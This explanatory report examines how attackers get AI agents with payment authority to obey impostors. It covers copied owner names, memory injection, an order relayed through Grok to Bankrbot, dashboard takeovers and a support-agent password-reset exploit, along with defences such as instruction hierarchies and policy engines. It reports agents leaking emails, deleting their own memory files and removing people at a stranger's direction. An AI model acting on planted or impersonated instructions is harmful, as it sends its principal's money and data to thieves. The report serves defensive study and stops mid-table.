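# Impersonating the owner of an AI agent that can sign payments, and defences with no single point of trust

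## How AI agents come to sign payments

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan how to reach a goal given in ordinary language, then carries out the steps through tools such as a browser, an email account or another company's software. Some agents can also renew a subscription, buy a data feed or settle a supplier's invoice without a person approving each purchase, which opens a new route for theft. Someone who successfully impersonates the owner needs neither the owner's password nor a stolen key, because the agent makes the payment for them and the order passes every check the bank or blockchain can run.

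An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for and whose instructions it should follow; "owner" is the everyday word when the principal is the person who set the agent up. *Signing authority* is the power to produce an authorisation that a bank, card network or blockchain will execute. An agent that only drafts payments for a person to approve lacks this authority. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction. Its "autonomous financial agent" keeps funds or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself without needing human approval for each one, and deals directly with payment networks, exchanges and other agents.

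### Forms of signing authority

The most direct way to let an agent sign payments is to give it access to a private key, the secret number that controls an account on a blockchain. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, an earlier survey of agents for blockchain, that agents that trade or pay on blockchains often need access to their users' private keys. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, the language model either controls the key itself or has delegated authority to sign. If the agent can read the key, anyone who breaks into the agent's machine may be able to copy it.

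A wallet service removes that weakness by signing payments when the agent requests them. Circle, the company behind the dollar-pegged token USDC, sells wallets that need two shares of a key to sign, and the agent never sees either share. The user can set daily or monthly spending limits and list the addresses that may receive money. The agent cannot leak the key because it never has it, but it can still ask the service to pay the wrong person.

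Agents can also spend through the card system. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, describes a Stripe wallet that gives an agent a one-time card or a payment token, which the wallet can restrict to one amount, currency and merchant. The agent never gets the underlying card or bank details. At launch a person had to approve every request, so by the definition above the agent had no signing authority of its own. Stripe planned to let users choose when agents could act without asking. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes other products that work through the customer's existing bank account. An agent with a bank login can do whatever the bank lets that login do.

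### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signature fits the message and was made with the matching private key. If someone changes one digit of the amount in a signed payment, the check fails.

A valid signature on a payment proves that someone or something with access to the key signed exactly that payment. It doesn't show who asked for the payment, what reason they gave, or whether the principal wanted it. Marino and Juels describe an OpenClaw agent, Lobstar Wilde, that accidentally sent a stranger tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip in cryptocurrency. Nobody had stolen the key, and the network accepted the payment because the signature was valid.

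When an AI agent signs a payment, a language model's interpretation of some text replaces a person's judgement about whether to sign. People are also tricked into signing things.

### One x402 payment, step by step

The clearest example of an agent signing payments is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone unused for years. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that a foundation for the protocol launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

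Suppose an agent requests a page of market data. The server answers with code 402 and a price. In the sample reply in the *x402 Specification v2*, the price is 10,000 of USDC's smallest units, or one cent, payable to a stated address within 60 seconds. The agent's wallet fills in a message with six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the payment is valid, and a random number that stops anyone from using the message twice. The wallet signs the message, and the agent repeats its request with the signed message attached.

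The server usually passes the message to an intermediary called a facilitator, which checks the signed payment and later submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator holds no funds, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. The specification lists six checks for the facilitator to make: the signature is valid, the payer has enough money, the amount covers the price, the time window is open, the details match the seller's terms, and a simulated transfer succeeds. In Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the server then processes the request, the facilitator submits the payment and waits for confirmation, and the server delivers the data with a receipt.

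Those checks all compare the message with the payer's account or the seller's terms, and none compares it with the instruction the agent was given. A payment can therefore pass them even when it breaks the principal's mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy, from whom, up to what amount and until when. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 780 payment objects that x402 verification could assess and that allowed some transfer outside the buyer's mandate. Verification against terms written by the merchant accepted 690 of them, and verification against terms derived from the mandate still accepted 120. The researchers designed these objects to contain faults, so the figures are weak evidence of how often live payments go wrong, but they show that a facilitator's approval is no evidence of the principal's consent.

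Coinbase describes the lack of sessions and authentication as a design goal, which is sensible for buying a cent's worth of data. The specification also leaves managing the client's budget out of scope. Any check on who is instructing the agent therefore has to happen before the wallet signs.

### Why the money is hard to get back

When an agent pays with a restricted card token, the issuer checks the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before money moves. On a blockchain, only the token contract, the program that keeps the balances, enforces limits, and it checks only the fields in the signed message. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,653 completed signed USDC payments on Base, a blockchain that grew out of Coinbase. About 98.7% of them took a route that let anyone holding the signed message submit it, although the payee was fixed.

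After a card payment has gone through, the cardholder can dispute it, and the card scheme's rules may force the merchant's side to return the money (a chargeback). An x402 payment is irreversible once executed. Coinbase's documentation describes a refund as a new transfer that the seller chooses to make, which a thief will not do. Dispute rights come from the card scheme and do not depend on the currency, so a debit card that draws on a stablecoin (a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar) still carries them, as the payments company Eco notes.

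Finality is qualified in one respect, because the contracts behind major stablecoins let the issuer block an address and freeze or confiscate what it holds, as Marino and Juels observe. This helps only if somebody notices the theft while the issuer can still reach the coins. Marino and Juels also take the continued popularity of stablecoins among money launderers as a sign that these controls have limits. Who ultimately bears the loss is a separate legal question.

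### How much agents pay today

By the third quarter of 2026, Base had carried over 138 million x402 payments in total, compared with roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis that Grigera Naón reports. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. Owners are also putting agents to work sooner, with the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment falling from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

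The sums are small, and much of the traffic may not come from agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about 52.7 million dollars across 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each. After Hodge removed self-payments and other anomalous flows, 25.6 million dollars remained, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents, or about 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars. The estimate may be too low, because both of Hodge's tests required varied amounts and so would miss an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same fee.

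Using another method, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly deflating result in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. They traced 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 paying addresses between September 2025 and June 2026. About 85% of the settlements were fictitious or internal to a cluster of linked wallets. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million since launch.

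Researchers struggle to tell agents from scripts because nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. For the same reason, a payment requested by an impostor looks like one requested by the principal. Spending by delegated card or bank login leaves no such public record, so the x402 totals cover only part of what agents spend.

### Three ways to take an agent's money

An attacker who steals a copy of the key can sign payments on their own machine, so the agent has no chance to refuse them. The owner can protect the remaining money by moving it to an account with a new key.

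Another method is to corrupt what the agent reads. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. For example, a line buried in a supplier's PDF might tell the agent to send the balance to a new address. False data can do similar damage, as when an invoice shows the wrong account number. Marino and Juels cite the agent AIxbt, which sent an attacker about $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether after what they call a command injection attack.

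The attacker can instead impersonate the agent's principal without stealing a key. If the agent believes the attacker, this is an *identity compromise*. The agent has relied on a *presented identity*, which is who someone appears to be from a name, a tone or a claim, when it needed a cryptographically verified identity.

Impersonation often uses prompt injection, as when an attacker sends an email forged to look like it came from the owner to an inbox that the agent reads. But each can happen without the other. Hidden text on a web page can inject instructions without claiming to come from anyone, and an impostor can write openly in the chat where the agent normally receives the owner's orders.

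The cases also differ in what the attacker holds afterwards. A key thief can bypass the agent and any limit that exists only in its software, whereas an impostor has only the agent's trust and must get every payment past the agent and whatever limits surround it. Replacing the key would not stop an impostor. Better checking of payments against mandates would not be enough by itself either, because if the agent can write its own mandate on an impostor's instructions, even a perfect check will approve the impostor's payment. *Signed but Unbound* treats manipulation of the agent before anyone signs the mandate as a separate problem, and examines only whether the blockchain enforces the mandate it receives.

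Security engineers distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who is asking, from *authorisation*, which settles what they may do. (x402 also uses "authorization" for the signed payment message itself.) In an identity compromise, the authorisation may be entirely in order, because the owner did permit the agent to pay suppliers and the agent stays within that permission. The mistake is in authentication, and every later step relies on that mistaken identity. How organisations should handle either task for software that acts with little supervision is still under discussion. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, outlines a project on the question.

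### A small firm's payments agent

In this example, a small firm has a payments agent that controls 50,000 dollars in stablecoin. The firm is the principal, and the person who set up the agent is the owner. The agent makes about 40 payments a day, averaging 60 dollars each, for a daily total of about 2,400 dollars. A person reviews a payment only if it exceeds 200 dollars.

These payments are much larger than the typical x402 purchase of a few cents, but payments above one dollar make up 95% of the value moved through x402, according to Chainalysis data in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. On the scale of autonomy that Mao and colleagues propose, the agent falls between "supervised", where people approve exceptions to strict limits, and "delegated", where the agent handles a broad range of transactions and people review them periodically.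 At the agent's normal rate of spending, the balance would last just under 21 days. The firm's rules require only the agent's signature for any payment of 200 dollars or less.

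## How an attacker passes as the agent's owner

An impostor can steal modest amounts from the small firm by convincing only its payments agent. Researchers and thieves have got AI systems to obey the wrong person by copying the owner's name, planting false records in an agent's memory, passing an order through a second agent, breaking into an agent's control panel, or asking a support agent to send a password reset for somebody else's account. The best-documented cases are experiments in which little or no money moved, and it is still unclear how much an AI tool contributed to the largest real theft.

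### A copied name in a new conversation

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers tried for two weeks to make six agents misbehave under conditions close to ordinary use. The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, could run commands and files, and talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The published cases show whom an agent will obey, but none involved a payment, so they don't show whether an agent would also make one.

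One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account's ID stays the same when its display name changes, so Ash detected that the ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

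Next the researcher opened a private channel with Ash under the same copied name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or the suspicions it had raised, and accepted the researcher as Chris because of the name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, Ash began to prepare a system shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

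The researcher's account ID was the same in both channels, so the evidence that exposed the first attempt was still available during the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions, so that the agent can check a sender's ID against it in every Discord conversation. They regard this as a partial fix, because an agent may also take orders through services that offer no stable ID.

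It is hard to say how often a copied name would work, because the study was designed to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they were. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. But Ash's refusal in one channel did not carry over to the next, so an attacker lost little by failing.

After the two weeks ended, Shapira used the same method to send Ash a false emergency. Posing as Chris, Shapira wrote that a certain man was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension stopped the post. Within minutes, several recipients were asking Shapira about the message. Nobody ran a comparison without the emergency, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the urgency and how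 much from the copied name.

In other cases, agents complied with people who did not pose as the owner. Mira and Doug, the two agents that used Claude, carried out most of the tasks that strangers gave them, such as listing, creating and transferring files. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the text of nine messages. A researcher writing to an agent called Jarvis mentioned its owner by name and said that a whole team would be writing in. Jarvis passed on emails in which the experimenters had planted a bank account number and a social security number.

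The agents refused many requests that looked suspicious. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message that used fake system tags to claim special authority. Shapira and colleagues infer that the agent responded to what the request would do and gave little weight to its formatting or claimed authority. If that holds more widely, a stranger's request may succeed when it looks routine, as a supplier's invoice does, even if a more dramatic request would fail.

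Even when agents refused an attack, their reasoning could be poor. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira from a personal address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected the message as social engineering. They then checked on Discord, where Andy's account replied "I am still me, your creator", and they took this as proof. If the warning had been true, the thief would have sent the same reply. Each agent also took reassurance from the other's agreement, although both relied on the same account.

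The researcher offered photographs and answers to personal questions instead. Doug refused these too, because the person making the claim had chosen the tests. Shapira and colleagues accept that argument but note that an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained the agent's trust. An agent that treats control of one account as conclusive proof of its owner's identity will keep obeying that account after a thief takes it over.

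### False memories

An agent that remembers earlier conversations can learn which suppliers the owner uses and how they like to be paid. An attacker can also leave instructions in that memory. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, examined this attack in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built on ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in total at the time.

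ElizaOS keeps private keys inside plugins, separate pieces of software that the language model can call without seeing the keys. As with a wallet service, though, the model still decides when to ask for a payment. To describe how an attacker might influence that decision, Patlan and colleagues divide everything the model has to work with at time *t*, its context, into four parts:

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

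The agent's context consists of what users type (*p*ₜ), data fetched from outside (*d*ₜ), fixed background knowledge (*k*) and the stored history of past interactions (*h*ₜ). Given this context, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions. An attacker adds text to one part of the context to try to make a particular sequence likely, such as a transfer to their own address. Direct prompt injection changes *p*ₜ, indirect prompt injection changes *d*ₜ, and memory injection changes *h*ₜ.

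The researchers began with a simple attack on *d*ₜ. They gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an account on X, then replied to it with a request to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network, where the funds were real. The word "my" was the only sign that the request came from someone entitled to the wallet. The researchers then stopped this attack by putting tags around text from X and telling the model to treat the tagged text as untrusted data.

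Memory injection got past that defence. In the team's example, a user, Melissa, sends the agent a Discord message containing instructions about where to send future transfers, followed by an ordinary question. The agent answers the question, but ElizaOS saves the whole message. Later another user, Bob, asks the agent on X to send some ether. The agent's memory covers both platforms, so the agent retrieves Melissa's text with the rest of its history and sends Bob's ether to the address she planted.

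Bob did ask for a transfer, so a check on his identity would find nothing wrong. The deception is in the stored text, which a stranger wrote but the agent treats as a reliable part of its own history. In the small firm, a false note that the owner had approved a supplier's new account number could sit in memory until the next genuine invoice arrived. The firm itself would then start the payment to the wrong account.

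An attacker can also plant memories directly by gaining access to the database or log files where the agent stores them. That requires a break-in, a badly set permission or an insider. The method in the Melissa example requires only a conversation with the agent, so many more people can use it.

Patlan and colleagues then built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 500 attack tests and more than 150 blockchain tasks, including transfers, trades and moving assets between blockchains. Memory injection was much harder to defend against than ordinary prompt injection, and warnings in the prompt were not enough once the stored history was corrupt. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples, substantially reduced the attacks' success. It also preserved the agents' usefulness on tasks with a single step, but settling an invoice usually takes several.

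A later case in *Agents of Chaos* shows the same problem when an agent's memory links to an outside document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and added a list of banned members and "holidays" with rules for how agents should behave. When reminded to consult it, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with Jarvis unprompted. The researcher never posed as the owner, but once the link was in Ash's memory, Ash treated a stranger's edits as standing instructions. The researcher could then change those instructions without persuading Ash again.

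### An order relayed by another agent

On 4 May 2026 a thief took 3 billion units of DRB, a token on the Base blockchain, from a wallet belonging to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet came from Bankr, whose X bot, Bankrbot, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

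CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts about it. The attacker wrote Grok a message containing Morse code. Grok translated it and publicly replied with a plain instruction for Bankrbot to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. CryptoSlate could not examine the original message because its author had deleted it, but Bankr has confirmed that a prompt injection led Grok to issue the instruction.

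Unlike the false "Chris", this deception involved a genuine account, so checking the account ID would not have exposed it. Grok supplied a translation that a user had asked for, and Bankrbot wrongly treated text from Grok's account as evidence of what the account's owner wanted. It is unclear whether anyone was even in a position to want the payment. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports, citing Bankr's founder, that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

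An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one model's output from becoming another model's instructions. Bankr mistakenly left this block out when it rewrote the agent, and has since added a stronger one.

Accounts of the theft differ on how the wallet got permission to make such a large transfer. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique blockchain token that unlocked the agent's full transfer powers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also reports that the attacker sent the token, and John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, adds that the wallet could make only limited transfers by default. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the token already in the wallet, and does not identify who put it there. These accounts are compatible if the attacker sent the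 token some time before the theft. If the gift did unlock the transfer, the system had a second flaw, unrelated to Grok's reply, because a stranger could expand the wallet's powers without its owner's consent.

BeInCrypto and John both put the tokens' value at about 174,000 dollars when they moved. CryptoSlate gives a range of 155,000 to 200,000 dollars, and the AI Incident Database gives 200,000. The estimates may differ because each outlet used a different price for a volatile token.

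Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some tokens as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for reporting security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a community group, called this theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after members had found out his personal details. The AI Incident Database says only that linked funds were "returned or converted", so the 80% figure rests mainly on Bankr's statement.

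### Taking over the owner's real channel

An attacker who breaks into the account or control panel that the owner uses does not need to imitate the owner, because the agent receives the attacker's orders through the same channel as the owner's.

An attacker seems to have passed as the agent's owner in the AIxbt theft, which Marino and Juels classed as command injection. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly entered the agent's secure dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, the account's maintainer called the attack a "dashboard access hack" and denied that it resulted from "agent manipulation".

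The two descriptions can both be right. The thief broke into the dashboard through a conventional intrusion, without tricking the language model. The thief then used the dashboard to give the agent orders, and the agent carried them out as though they came from its operator. The maintainer's distinction matters for prevention, because training the agent to spot suspicious posts would not have helped. But the maintainer has an interest in defending the agent, and The Block cautiously described the loss as either a scam or an exploit.

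The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, uses Binance's own report to trace the theft to June, when an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer, and the engineer installed malware hidden in a coding assignment.

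*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets connected to the internet, and they then took bitcoin and other assets.

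The AI tool is known to have helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others. Constantin's opening summary says they used it to take control of the wallets, but the dated sequence of events doesn't support that. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) similarly notes that Binance did not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. A cyber expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats the company's AI tools as part of the hack, which is accurate in the sense that one of them helped the attackers reach the two other computers.

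The tool may have accepted orders from the hijacked computer as though the engineer had typed them. That would make it another case of a captured channel, but this is a guess. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance described its findings as preliminary and withheld some technical details to avoid helping other attackers.

The last step of the theft resembles the deception of a payments agent. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported that the company had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers had submitted withdrawals through a service with the power to get them signed. But that service accepted a stolen credential, so the theft is better evidence about signing systems in general than about how easily language models can be deceived.

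### Changing the details through a support agent

A thief can also get into the owner's real account by asking the company that runs it for access. Most services have a way to restore access for people who lose their passwords, and an AI support agent may now handle the request. Instagram used one called High Touch Support. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had taken over accounts by asking the chatbot to change the email address. The claims coincided with the takeover of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

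Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker told the assistant to link a target's account to a new email address. The assistant seems to have needed very little persuasion to send a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker reset the password.

Meta, which owns Instagram, gave a different explanation in a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), the company said that the support tool itself had worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the address the user supplied matched the one on the account. Because it didn't, the system sent password reset links to addresses unconnected with the account.

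Meta has an interest in blaming a bug, but its explanation fits the video, in which the attacker mostly just asks. If the explanation is correct, the case is weaker evidence that chatbots are easily persuaded than early headlines implied. A more sceptical assistant might have stopped some of the requests, but a working comparison of two email addresses would have stopped every request that used an unfamiliar one, however convincing the attacker was.

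Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be lower because the count includes some accounts that their rightful owners may have accessed. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported further takeovers a day after the company had declared the problem solved.

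Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected users. Android Authority reported that the attackers bypassed it. Meta wrote in its letter that the attackers logged in only to accounts without it, and the hackers who released the video said the same, according to Krebs on Security. Meta and its attackers had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement makes the bypass claim doubtful.

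No payments agent was involved, but the same mistake at an email provider or wallet company could give a thief the account an owner uses to direct such an agent. The agent would then receive the thief's orders through the correct account, as in the AIxbt case.

### Where the identity checks stopped

The agents that obeyed an impostor all judged who was giving orders by the identity presented to them. Ash relied on a name and a tone of voice, ElizaOS on a phrase in a post or a line in its own records, and AIxbt on the fact that a prompt had arrived through the dashboard. Bankrbot was dealing with a genuine account but still mistook the origin of the order. The Meta case fits this pattern less well, since the decisive failure was probably in ordinary code, and too little is known about Binance's tool to say whether it fits.

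A check on account IDs would have exposed the false Chris, but it would have approved Grok's reply, Bob's request and any order from a stolen login, because each came from the right account. The agent lacked evidence that the owner wanted that particular payment to go to that particular recipient, so it had to infer this from text. A language model cannot reliably tell which parts of that text come from its principal.

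## Why a deceived agent treats the attacker as authorised

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. The owner's order, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page all end up in that sequence. The software around the model adds markers that label each part with a role, such as "user" or "tool". But the markers are tokens too, and how strongly they affect the model's behaviour depends on its training.

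Models often infer a passage's role from its style instead. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. The models treated text that imitated a trusted role as coming from that role, whatever its label. The researchers also forged passages in the style of a model's own reasoning and put them into user messages and tool results. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with a baseline near zero. The finding is consistent with Ash accepting a familiar name and tone, although nobody has run the probes on Ash.

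### Ranking instructions by source

Developers have tried to fix this by training models to rank instructions by where they come from. In the ranking that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) use in *IH-Challenge*, system instructions come first, followed by those of the application's developer, the user and finally any tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that obeys the *i*-th source, counting from the top. The model should then narrow its options one source at a time:

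*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The model ignores a lower-ranked instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the owner has forbidden new payees, the model ignores an invoice for payment to a new account. But if nobody has mentioned new payees, there is no conflict, and the rule gives the model no reason to ignore the invoice.

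Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini to keep high-ranking rules when low-ranking messages conflicted with them. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a rule and revised them using the results, while a short program checked whether each answer kept the rule. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about one time in eight.

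Tests of other models give mixed results. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models ranked system and user instructions inconsistently, even when the conflict was only about formatting. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance ranging from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models upheld system instructions against users in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's task against text in tool results in only 69.6%. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads invoices, because their text reaches it in tool results.

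Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested what models respond to when they misjudge which instruction takes priority. They gave 14 open-weight models the same conflicting instructions, changing only their order, role and label. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed a policy less often when it was at the top of the system message than when the same words came first as a labelled user message. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned or hedged the conflict, so an owner would rarely learn of it. They also cite an earlier finding from *Control Illusion* that a phrase claiming authority, such as "CEO requires", in a user message swayed models more than the system role did.

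Even perfect ranking would not stop an impersonator who uses the same channel as the real user, because it ranks channels and not people. The real Chris and the false Chris both wrote to Ash through Discord. If the software gives every Discord message the user's rank, a model that follows the ranking will obey them both.

### The confused deputy

The agent holds the right to spend and can use all of it for any request it accepts. Hardy described the general problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, with an example that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named a file in the protected directory that held billing information. The user had no right to alter that file,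 but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information with the debugging output.

The operating system's permission check correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to BILL, but it was not designed to check whether the user could. *Proof-of-Continuity* reduces the problem to four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. In the small firm, the impostor is the user, the payments agent is the deputy, and the privilege is the right to spend from the firm's wallet.

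An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it may act on any sentence it reads, whereas the compiler's user had to put a file name in one particular place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes one way this could lead to a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its order. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to delegation in which a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long.

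The usual remedy is for the deputy to act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can open the personnel database but the employee can't, so the agent should refuse. This works if the agent knows who is asking. An agent that mistakes a stranger for the owner will check the owner's permissions and find that they allow the request.

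### What carries over to a new session

When Ash met the false Chris in a private channel, it no longer had the suspicion from the first channel. Many safeguards have the same weakness. Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that the filters companies put around agents usually judge each message alone, so an attacker can spread an attack over many sessions in pieces that each look harmless. Memory, files and database entries do carry over between sessions, often without a record of which message produced them. A stranger's claim about a supplier's bank details can become a line in a weekly summary, and in a later session the agent may read that line as the firm's own information.

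An agent may be able to save a false belief as a standing instruction. At every turn, OpenClaw loads a set of text files, including the agent's operating instructions, into the model's context. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents in their study could edit all of these files. Saved notes can also affect whether an agent follows its owner's current instructions. When Laddha and colleagues put a user's instruction and a conflicting saved note in separate messages, the model followed the later one more often in 16 of 26 model settings.

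Checking the full message history is only a partial defence. Azarafrooz gave a language model the full log of past messages and asked it to find attacks. The model caught roughly half as many attacks when they were rewritten to be visible only across sessions. A version that kept just the 50 most suspicious fragments did better. The test used 54 scenarios of each kind and models from one company, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure its size well.

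### Why the later checks pass

Suppose an impostor persuades the firm's agent to pay 180 dollars to a new supplier. The wallet service receives the order from the agent's usual server with the agent's real credential and signs the payment with the real key, so the blockchain accepts it. A fraud system looking for a stolen password or an unfamiliar device would find neither.

All of these checks give correct results, because the agent did order the payment. Mao and colleagues looked for this pattern throughout agent commerce. For each pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's defences. They identified 12 such routes, some of them still speculative.

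### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues attribute much of what they saw to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is merely talking to and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's instructions state who the owner is, but give the model no way to verify a claim to be that person. In practice the agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". The study was designed to provoke failures, but this description agrees with Laddha and colleagues' finding that the order of instructions alone can determine which one is followed.

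They also separate contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. They classify the agent's lack of a private workspace as contingent and the model's inability to separate instructions from data as fundamental, and they expect the second problem to persist even if developers add an authentication layer. They are probably right about the model, but a payment also passes through software outside it, which can verify a sender or refuse a recipient without interpreting any prose.

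### APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test of such outside software. In a public contest with a 6,500-dollar prize pool, people tried to talk a payments agent at a simulated bank into sending money where it shouldn't. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The model acted alone in about 119,000 evaluations. In about 107,000 others, a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the agent, checked every transfer against fixed rules before it happened.

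| Level | Payments the policy allowed | Evaluations, model alone | Share with a payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 19,594 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 25,901 | 3.0% |
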